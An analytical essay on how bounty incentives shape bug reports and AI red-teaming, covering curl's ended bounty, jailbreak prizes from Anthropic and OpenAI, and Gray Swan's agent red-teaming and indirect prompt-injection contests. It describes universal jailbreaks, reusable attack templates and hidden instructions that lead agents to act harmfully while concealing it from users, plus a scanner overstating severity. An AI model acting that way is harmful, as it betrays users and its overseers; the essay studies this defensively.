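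Reporters could spare the programme much of this work by checking their findings first, but they have little reason to. Suppose an AI tool's finding has a 5% chance of being valid, and it costs $1 to send and $20 to check. Sending it unchecked earns the reporter $49 on average, while checking it first and sending it only if valid earns about $30. The check would save the programme about $34 in triage, more than the check costs, but would leave the reporter $19 worse off. Checking also takes time, during which a rival may report the same flaw.

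### Duplicates

Rivals who use the same tools are more likely to submit duplicates, as Stenberg also mentioned in his talk. News of one flaw also leads to duplicates by attracting people to similar ones. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches for related mistakes.

Suppose everyone who runs a particular tool will find the same valid flaw, and each is equally likely to report it first. People will keep joining until the bounty divided by the number of reporters falls to the cost of making a report. If a report costs $200, a $1,000 bounty attracts five reporters. If it costs $1, the bounty attracts up to 1,000, all reporting the same flaw. Cheap reports can also drive out careful researchers. Someone who needs a 20% chance of winning to cover their costs will not compete with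 twenty people who can each produce a report for $1, though they may still look for flaws that the tool can't find.

Duplicates can also help a sponsor estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two testers search independently, one finding 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. The first tester found two thirds of the second tester's flaws, and so probably found about two thirds of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 30, of which the testers have found 25 between them. The estimate will be too low if both used the same AI tool and missed the same flaws. The sponsor can't make this estimate if the second tester, who earns nothing for duplicates, only reports flaws that seem likely to be new.

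### Inflated severity

Under curl's old rewards, a reporter who persuaded the team that a low-severity flaw was medium earned an extra $2,000. Even if that worked only one time in ten, the attempt was worth $200 on average, and the reporter had nothing to lose except perhaps some reputation. When curl decided in October 2026 to handle less serious vulnerabilities in public, some people worried that researchers would mistake a dangerous one for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considered the risk low because it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Over the previous few years, his team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

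Reporters can honestly disagree with a project about whether a bug is a vulnerability. In March 2022 someone reported that a malicious server could close a connection partway through a message and leave curl running in an endless loop. Stenberg classed it as an ordinary bug because it seriously affected only applications that already allowed transfers to go on forever, but the reporter disagreed. Stenberg noted that reporters have often spent a lot of time on a finding and have money and prestige at stake, so they may sincerely consider it a vulnerability when the project does not.

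### The end of curl's bounty

curl launched its bounty programme in April 2019. It always attracted what Stenberg called "luck seekers", who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever they found without analysing it. But he could usually dismiss their reports quickly. By about the end of 2023, the project had received 415 reports, of which 64 were vulnerabilities and 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The remaining two thirds were neither.

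AI made bad reports harder to recognise. On 28 December 2023, a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a nonexistent memory error in curl, in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times looking for the error, then asked the reporter where it was. After several answers that made no sense, he closed the report that afternoon.

In 2025 the share of reports that the curl team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%, from somewhat above 15% in earlier years. Stenberg blamed AI "slop" and a drop in the quality of other reports, some of which probably came from people who had been misled by AI but didn't say they had used it. He also felt that many reporters argued at length that their findings were important but rarely helped to fix them. The programme had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and he considered it a success, but he announced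 in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that rewards would stop on 31 January 2026, to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". He decided against charging people to submit reports, partly because a fee would keep out some who had found real flaws.

curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where developers share code. The flood of reports soon subsided, though Stenberg acknowledged that the move might have been part of the reason. GitHub's reporting system turned out not to suit the project, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

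### What arrived without a reward

Reports then came in faster than ever, and they were much better. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's April post, *High-Quality Chaos*. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was already working more than he ever had, and his wife said she was concerned about his hours. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July to rest, a break he announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

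Reports kept arriving in large numbers after the break. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 24 October that about ten new ones had come in each day during one stretch that month. In his 9 October newsletter, he wrote that curl had 24 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, a record for one release. One of them was of high severity. In May, as far as he knew, curl had last published a vulnerability at that level in October 2023. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he said that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

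### Did ending the reward help?

curl's experience shows that a project can attract plenty of reports without paying for them. A published vulnerability is a credential for a security researcher, so a report can still be worth sending when B is zero in dollars. Someone who values the credit at $50 and can produce a report for $1 needs only a 2% chance of success. Bounties originally compensated people for long hours of searching, and AI tools have removed much of that labour.

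It is harder to say why the quality improved. People who sent junk reports hoping for money may have left, or better tools may have stopped producing them. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

Tools alone don't seem to explain curl's improvement, because some paid programmes didn't improve at the same time. At Bugcrowd, a large bounty company, submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, around the time curl's reports improved, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Google was still complaining about invalid reports in October. This suggests that rewards do attract people who don't check their findings, but the comparison is rough because these programmes cover very different software from curl. However, HackerOne's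 figures for 2025 show that reports to other paid open-source programmes, such as those of Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply, so a reward alone evidently doesn't cause a flood of reports.

Removing the reward also doesn't stop people or tools from inflating severity. In autumn 2026 curl joined a free service in which the AI company Anthropic scans important open-source software. On 5 November Anthropic emailed curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the claims, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference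 is because curl decided to be stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. But Anthropic stood to gain no bounty, so the rest is more likely due to the scanner's bad judgment than to greed.

The available figures for curl are as follows.

| Reports | Did curl pay rewards? | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to about the end of 2023 | Yes | 15% (64 of 415) |
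| 2025 | Yes | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | About 15–16% |
| Anthropic's batch, November 2026 | No | 11% (5 of 45) |

The rate in spring 2026 was no better than in the early paid years. So the figures suggest only that payment worked badly when AI could write a convincing report but could not reliably find a flaw, not that paid reports are always worse.

### GitHub pays proven researchers more

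Large companies mostly kept their bounties in 2026 but changed the terms. GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would split its programme into public rewards, open to anyone, and higher rewards for invited researchers with at least one critical finding, two high-severity, four medium or seven low.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
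| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public rewards are at most half what they were. A critical finding used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

Cutting rewards alone would discourage researchers who invest in their reports more than those who spend almost nothing. For a $250 bounty, a researcher with costs of $200 needs an 80% chance of payment to break even, while someone with costs of $1 needs only 0.4%. GitHub therefore also limits newcomers to four submissions on the public programme until they have a good enough record.

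That limit can make checking worthwhile. Suppose a newcomer has 20 findings from an AI tool, each with a 5% chance of being a medium-severity flaw worth $2,000, and can check each one for $20. With no limit, sending all 20 unchecked earns about $2,000 on average, and checking them first would cost $400 without raising the payout. With a limit of four submissions, sending four at random earns about $400 on average, while checking all 20 and sending the valid ones earns about $1,600 after costs. The chance to join the better-paid programme makes a good record more valuable. These incentives depend on GitHub and HackerOne being able to stop people from opening new accounts.

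GitHub had already started requiring a working demonstration of harm, and giving company merchandise instead of cash for findings that led to a fix but posed no significant risk. But researchers in the invitation-only programme still earn $12,500 more for a high-severity finding than for a medium-severity one, so they have as much reason as ever to argue about the rating.

### Apple limits open reports

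In June, Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. The Financial Times publicized the change around the start of August. Apple hasn't disclosed the limit, but researchers who reach it must wait 30 days unless they ask for a higher quota. Ticong (2026) explained in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* that Apple can also freeze a researcher's reports for 180 days for repeatedly sending unchecked AI findings.

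Like GitHub's limit, a quota gives people a reason to send only their best findings, but it also restricts productive researchers. Bynario, a seven-person company in Milan, said ChatGPT had helped it find more than 50 possible flaws in Apple's Mac software in three weeks. The quota initially stopped it from reporting one that could expose protected data. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* says Apple contacted the company because of the newspaper's reporting. Apple later fixed the flaw and credited Bynario's founder. Without press coverage, a researcher might have had to wait to report the flaw.

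Apple's "Target Flags" give researchers less to gain by exaggerating a flaw's severity. The flags are built into Apple's operating systems, and a researcher can capture one only by gaining a particular kind of control, such as the ability to run code. *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* quotes a statement by Apple that its software can verify the capture automatically and that the flag determines the reward. The method suits flaws that give an attacker a well-defined power, but it would be harder to apply to vaguer dangers.

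### Google pauses a programme

Google went furthest in restricting its bounty for open-source software. In March, after a surge of AI-generated reports, it demanded stronger proof and stopped paying for some less important flaws. Keverenge (2026) recounted in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* that some reports gave an invented way to trigger a flaw, while others described real mistakes in code that an attacker could never reach. The March changes apparently weren't enough, because on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products altogether.

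Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. According to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, it still accepts reports about its software supply chain, such as ways to tamper with code before it reaches users. It expects to say more about the programme's future in early 2027. Suspending the bounty saves Google from paying for triage, but it turns away people with a valid finding who have no other programme to send it to.

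None of the three companies appears to have published the share of reports it accepted before and after these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether GitHub's and Apple's limits mainly removed bad reports or reduced good and bad ones alike.

### Do bounties find serious flaws?

Google's other programmes suggest that bounties remain useful. The company paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to SecurityWeek. It cut many rewards for flaws in Chrome, some to a tenth of their former size, but still offers up to $250,000 for a complete chain of exploits. Google would probably not offer that much if it thought its own staff and tools could find every flaw.

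curl's 87 vulnerabilities cost a little over $1,100 each in rewards, which is cheap if one ignores the time spent on the other reports. Few of them were very dangerous, partly because people had already examined the code so thoroughly. A longer relationship with skilled researchers may work at least as well as an open race. Over about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find flaws that led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person had ever found. They also contributed dozens of changes to the code, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *A curl audit by Aisle*.

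### Paying for discovery but not repair

Most bounty hunters have no financial reason to help with repairs, because they are rewarded only for finding flaws. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which a bonus for one task draws effort away from another. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, tried to reduce it by spending 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012 and paid for curl's rewards for years. In spring 2026 it stopped accepting new submissions because AI had made flaws so much easier to find that this split no longer made sense, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, lost this funding and stopped paying for reports.

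curl had received the 20% share for each flaw that earned a bounty. But it got nothing for the work of rejecting a bad report, and in 2025 that meant more than nineteen reports out of twenty.

Anthropic's November batch shows how quickly a backlog can form even when reports are good. Of the 45 findings, 41 described real problems of some kind, and 11 of those still had no fix when Stenberg wrote about them 13 days after the email. Many findings came with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through a long report and write the fix.

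Paying for repairs would help with some of this. Google suggested that people shut out by its October pause try its Patch Rewards Program instead. A proposed fix is easier to screen than a claim that a bug is dangerous. In January Stenberg said that curl runs about 200 sets of automatic checks on proposed changes to its code, so nobody has to review one until it passes. By October, however, the project was receiving so many AI-assisted changes, of such uneven quality, that it limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

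Stenberg told his audience in Stockholm that assessing a report takes hours to days, but that fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly so that volunteers can share the work. Stenberg accepted that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw before users received a fix.

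## What does an unclaimed jailbreak prize show about a model's safety?

Software bounties receive reports all the time, but a prize for a universal jailbreak can go months without a winner. The developer may then cite this as evidence that its safeguards work. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely participants were to find a universal jailbreak if one existed.

### Anthropic's two-month test

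In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. The safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people, most of them from a pool of 800 applicants, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

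None of the 113 reports contained a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. An answer counted if an automatic grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Nine reports had more than six answers that counted. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five.

The participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly about 3,200 to 7,400), or about 26 hours per active person. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour, because payments rose with the number of questions answered.

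One report seemed at first to contain answers to every question. Anthropic did not count it because it traced the result to a mistake in setting up the system, not to a weakness in the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would benefit from either kind of fault. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, so the test provides little evidence about a system lenient enough to release.

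### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants passed at least one level. They had more than 300,000 chats with the model and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

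Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's challenge in the first five days. Four teams did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had stopped after the fifth day, it would have reported an unclaimed prize even though its safeguards had the same vulnerability.

Anthropic owed $30,000 under its rules but paid $55,000, because it also rewarded the two teams that had passed every level without qualifying for either prize. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, confirms the total in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

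Anthropic points out that participants had some advantages over a real attacker. The automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week. The grader also made mistakes, and a prize can go unclaimed because the grader misses a winner. Anthropic found that a corrected rerun would have changed 0.26% of the grader's verdicts, and it regraded the work of two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

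### OpenAI's biology bounties

When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI started its own series of bounties that month.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Who can earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | First finder |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | First finder |
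| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000 | First finder |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 | Not stated |

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer, but OpenAI left it out in April 2026.

In July 2026 OpenAI offered the $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak", without the word "first". It may now pay everyone who finds one, or it may still pay only the first and have left that condition out of the public announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took part in any of these bounties, how long they worked or whether anyone won.

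### What a first prize buys

Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and 20 equally skilled testers compete for a $25,000 first prize, each with an independent 5% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that somebody wins. The sponsor pays about $16,000 on average, and each tester can expect a twentieth of that, about $800. If the sponsor paid every finder in full, each tester could expect $1,250.

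A tester may have to do a lot of work for $800. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Anthropic's later bounties found four universal jailbreaks in an older version of the classifiers. These took 27 hours on average, by the finders' own estimates. A tester who planned to spend that long would expect to earn about $30 an hour, or half that if they thought there was only a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak existed.

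With 100 testers instead of 20, somebody would almost certainly win, but each could expect only about $250. Raising the prize to $50,000 doubles what each tester can expect, but testers may still find better-paid work. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for ordinary security flaws to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Money is not the only motive for attempting a jailbreak. Anthropic's public challenge opened without a prize, and 13,960 people tried it during the week. Most of them probably didn't try for long, since only 339 passed at least one level.

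### What silence proves

Suppose half of 200 models have a weakness that would allow a universal jailbreak, and a developer offers a prize for breaking each model. If the search finds an existing weakness 64% of the time, testers break 64 of the weak models. The prize goes unclaimed for the other 36 and for the 100 models without the weakness, so the chance that a model with an unclaimed prize is weak is 36/136, or about 26%. If the search finds a weakness only 10% of the time, 90 weak models remain among 190, and the chance is about 47%. That is close to the 50% chance before the search, so the unclaimed prize is almost no evidence that a model lacks the weakness.

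In general, if a weakness has probability p beforehand and the search would find it with probability d, the probability after an unclaimed prize is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Chance that the search finds an existing weakness | Result if 50% likely beforehand | Result if 90% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 64% | 26% | 76% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. For someone who starts out 90% sure that a jailbreak exists, an unclaimed prize is reassuring only after a very thorough search.

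The size of the prize affects how hard people look. If the 20 testers gave up early and each had only a 0.5% chance of success, their combined chance would be about 10% instead of 64%. The combined chance would also fall if they all tried the same methods. Some finders may keep quiet, perhaps because they want to use the jailbreak or publish it. If half of them kept quiet, the chance of a report would drop from 64% to 40%, and an unclaimed prize would lower a 50% suspicion only to 38%.

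Anthropic's later bounties are a real example. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column of the table shows how many attacks got answers to all eight.

| Version of the classifiers | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
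|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

No one found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version during its bounty, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The unclaimed prize was still useful evidence that such jailbreaks were hard to find, which matters because most attackers are not experts, but it was not evidence that none existed.

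The final version received the fewest queries, 198,000. If testers had found universal jailbreaks in it at the same rate as in the older system, they would still have had about a 32% chance of finding none. The lack of a winner is therefore weak evidence that the final version is better than the older one. The single high-risk vulnerability is stronger evidence, because at the older system's rate testers would have had only about a 12% chance of finding one or none. But at the two-stage version's rate that chance would have been 48%, so the bounty can't show which of the two newer versions is safer. These figures are rough because they treat all queries as equally likely to succeed, and because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two versions.

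### Should a partial jailbreak count?

In his blog post *Constitutional Classifiers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal of Anthropic's first test was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed "concerning gaps".

Sharma and colleagues have a serious argument for the target. They are mainly worried about people without scientific training, who would need help with nearly every step of a long process and could not tell whether an answer was correct. The best participant in the two-month test had a 60% success rate. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a ten-step process would get all ten only 0.6% of the time.

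That reasoning is weaker for someone who already knows most of the process. A person who needed help with only two steps would succeed 36% of the time. The steps may also differ greatly in difficulty, as the questions in the test did. Only four reports had an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had an answer to the easiest.

The result also depends on how "universal" is defined. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as one that works on a majority, but Anthropic required answers to all ten. Under the majority definition, the nine reports with answers to at least seven questions would arguably have qualified, and the test would not have been a null result. However, Sharma and colleagues judged that many answers scored highly with the grader without being much use to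 an attacker.

Anthropic did pay for partial success, so Willison's objection applies more to the headline than to the payments. The company has since moved closer to an all-or-nothing prize. For its last two rounds, it raised the maximum to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also added 5% for each especially detailed answer, because participants in the first test had no financial reason to improve an answer once it reached half the detail of an unguarded model's.

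Steeper rewards make sense if Anthropic mainly wants to find and fix universal jailbreaks. But partial findings also provided the best evidence about the final version, and testers now have less reason to report them. Contests that pay for many separate attacks have less of this problem.

### Discretion, thresholds and secrecy

OpenAI's discretionary awards for partial success can lead testers to hold findings back. Suppose a tester has a prompt that gets the model to answer four out of five questions, and thinks there is a 10% chance of getting the fifth. Reporting the prompt now would let OpenAI block it and end the attempt. With a $50,000 prize, continuing is worth $5,000 on average, so a tester who cares only about money would report early only if they expected a larger award. OpenAI publishes no amounts for partial success, so the tester has little basis for expecting one.

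OpenAI's announcements don't explain why these awards are discretionary. A fixed price list might lead to arguments over which findings qualify, like those bug reporters have with software companies over severity. Discretion can also work in a tester's favour, as it did for the two teams that shared $25,000 in Anthropic's public challenge.

OpenAI's separate safety bounty, which mainly covers AI agents that take harmful actions, normally requires a reporter to make a failure happen at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that rare failures can also do serious damage. If a safeguard fails once in 100 attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through.

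OpenAI wants proof that a failure is not a fluke, though it makes some allowance for rarer failures with serious effects. Rare failures take many attempts to verify. A reviewer would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100 failure, whereas five are enough for a failure that happens half the time. But a developer can automate repeated attempts, so it could accept much rarer failures.

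Confidentiality is harder for outsiders to overcome. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounties sign an agreement that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Developers have good reason to keep working jailbreaks and dangerous answers secret. But the numbers of testers, hours worked and questions answered would not help an attacker, and Anthropic has published all of these. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell what an unclaimed prize means. A developer could also publicise its unclaimed prizes and keep quiet about the claimed ones.

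### How developers use the results

The results of a jailbreak prize can affect whether a company releases a model. In May 2025, Anthropic launched a bounty of up to $25,000 to test classifiers it was developing to meet its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of protections that its policy requires for more dangerous models. A company that treats an unclaimed prize as a reason to release a model has an incentive to keep the search short or make the target hard to reach.

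Anthropic usually reports the size of the search along with the result. In its post on the newer classifiers, it states that nobody has yet discovered a universal jailbreak in the final version, after 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours of searching. That is accurate, but the post omits the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the two-stage version. Readers learn only from the footnote in the technical paper that a similar system had passed its bounty and then failed a more determined search.

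OpenAI publishes less about its bounties. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing, but includes no bounty results and leaves further detail to a longer document. In another account of Astra's development, OpenAI says its automated testing had found universal jailbreaks, which it used to strengthen GPT-5.6's defences against misuse for hacking. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates depend on which attacks OpenAI chose, but unlike an unclaimed prize alone, they allow a comparison between models.

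Another approach is to measure how much a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The $300 figure is informative by itself, but the results for the other two models are again null results, and their value depends on how much FAR.AI spent trying to jailbreak them.

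## How do prize rules shape what red-teaming contests find?

A sponsor can learn more from a contest that pays for many separate attacks than from a jailbreak prize that nobody claims. The contest produces successful and failed attacks on every model, so the sponsor can compare the models. But participants look for the weaknesses that earn prizes, so the results depend on the prize rules as well as on the models.

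Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests of this kind. Gray Swan says 631 participants attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes in its first contest, in autumn 2024. By December 2026 it had run 19 contests and paid out more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

One of the largest red-teaming contests took place in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as the main sponsor. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools to do things such as buy goods or open files. They tried to make 22 models misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as revealing another patient's medical records. Gray Swan called each success a "break" and released the target behaviours in four waves. An automated panel judged the attempts, and government experts heard appeals.

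### Where the $171,800 went

The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the money into five parts.

| Part | Total | Who could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank prizes | $86,000 | The 40 to 100 people with the most breaks, in a wave or overall |
| Shared pool | $45,000 | Everyone with a break, in proportion to their number of breaks |
| First-break bonuses | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a model on all of a wave's behaviours |
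| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 for each of the 20 people who reported the most |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new participants with a break |

The rank prizes were fairly flat. First place overall earned $2,000, fifth place $1,000 and tenth place $500, so participants had less reason to gamble than they would with a single prize. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) set out a steeper schedule, with $10,000 for the top four teams and nothing for anyone else. That contest still produced 208,095 unique attacks from 839 participants, according to *LLMail-Inject* (2025). A sponsor can evidently get many attempts without paying most participants, although a team far below fourth place had no financial reason to continue.

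The shared pool gave people outside the top ranks such a reason. In Gray Swan's example, $15,000 split across 3,000 breaks would pay $5 each. But participants had to earn at least $100 in total before Gray Swan paid them, or 20 breaks at that rate. Smaller sums carried over to later contests. Of the almost 2,000 people who took part, 161 won cash, about 8%.

Breaking a strong model earned the same share of the pool as breaking a weak one. At the contest's success rates, the most resistant model took about 68 attempts on average to break and the least resistant took about 15, so it made sense to start with the weak models. But each combination of model and behaviour counted only once per person, so anyone who wanted to keep earning had to move on to harder targets.

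The first-break bonuses were winner-take-all prizes that rewarded speed and focusing on one model. Someone who broke a model on only eight of a wave's nine behaviours earned no bonus. This resembles a near miss in a bounty for a universal jailbreak, except that participants here could use a different attack for each behaviour.

Gray Swan also paid for harmless requests that a model refused. A model that refused every request would never break but would be useless, so these awards let Gray Swan check whether a resistant model was merely overcautious.

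The newcomer awards brought in new people, but they paid only for a first break, so a newcomer's best plan was to find the easiest target quickly. The contest could also lead to a job. The top ten could have fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and the person in fourth place later became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan.

### One trick, many targets

Suppose a participant finds a trick that gets 20 of the models to reveal a secret, which earns 20 breaks. Finding a second, unrelated way to get the secret from those models would earn the same participant nothing more. A developer would learn more from the second trick than from the twentieth use of the first, because fixing one weakness would leave the other open. The prize rules encouraged participants to try each successful trick on as many models and behaviours as possible rather than look for another kind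 of weakness.

The rule for needless refusals was stricter, because each person's reports had to be "meaningfully distinct from each other" even if they concerned different models or behaviours. Applying this rule to breaks would have discouraged repetition, but judges would have had to decide whether thousands of attacks were really different.

The results contain a lot of repetition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, describes groups of almost identical attacks that each worked on at least five behaviours. One template succeeded on 58% of the behaviours in tests on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. This repetition is useful to know about, because an attacker with one good trick may be able to use it almost anywhere, but it also makes the number of breaks a poor guide to the number of separate weaknesses.

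The ranking also reached a ceiling. The top five participants all finished with 924 breaks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed (Gray Swan, 2025). Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken every combination available. If so, the rank prizes gave the five most productive attackers no reason to keep looking for new weaknesses. The top ten participants supplied about 14% of all breaks and won about 31% of the prize money.

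### What an attack success rate measures

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000 succeeded, an overall success rate of about 3.5%. The rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Despite these low rates, participants broke every model on every behaviour.

These percentages depend partly on the rule that each combination counted once. Suppose a model has an easy behaviour that attackers can trigger on half of their attempts and a hard one that they can trigger on one attempt in 100. A participant who triggers each behaviour once needs about 2 attempts for the easy one and 100 for the hard one, so the success rate is 2 in 102, or about 2%. If the contest paid for every success, the same participant could spend all 102 attempts on the easy behaviour and succeed about 51 times, a rate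 of 50% against the same model.

The number of attempts on each model in the 2025 contest fits this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the hardest models to break, received 118,905 attempts, more than any other model and about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, one of the easiest.

The success rate also depends on the method of averaging. In the example, the plain average of the two behaviours' rates is 25.5%, not 2%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average rate of 12.7% across its categories of attack, while dividing all breaks by all attempts gives 3.5%. Giving each behaviour equal weight could produce a gap like that. Comparing success rates from two contests therefore requires checking how each organiser calculated them.

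### The prompt-injection contest

A later Gray Swan contest focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. The prize pool was $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

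Overall, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded. But participants could test an attack privately before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, and about 12.8% of those succeeded. The mobile industry association GSMA encouraged this kind of selection in its own *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* by breaking ties in favour of the participant with the higher share of successful submissions. Such a rule gives people a reason to check their work, but it also raises the success rate per submission without any change in the models.

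The contest's most and least resistant models look very different on three measures.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Successful share of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

These rates probably overstate how likely an agent is to do something harmful in ordinary use. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the extra filters that some of them normally use.

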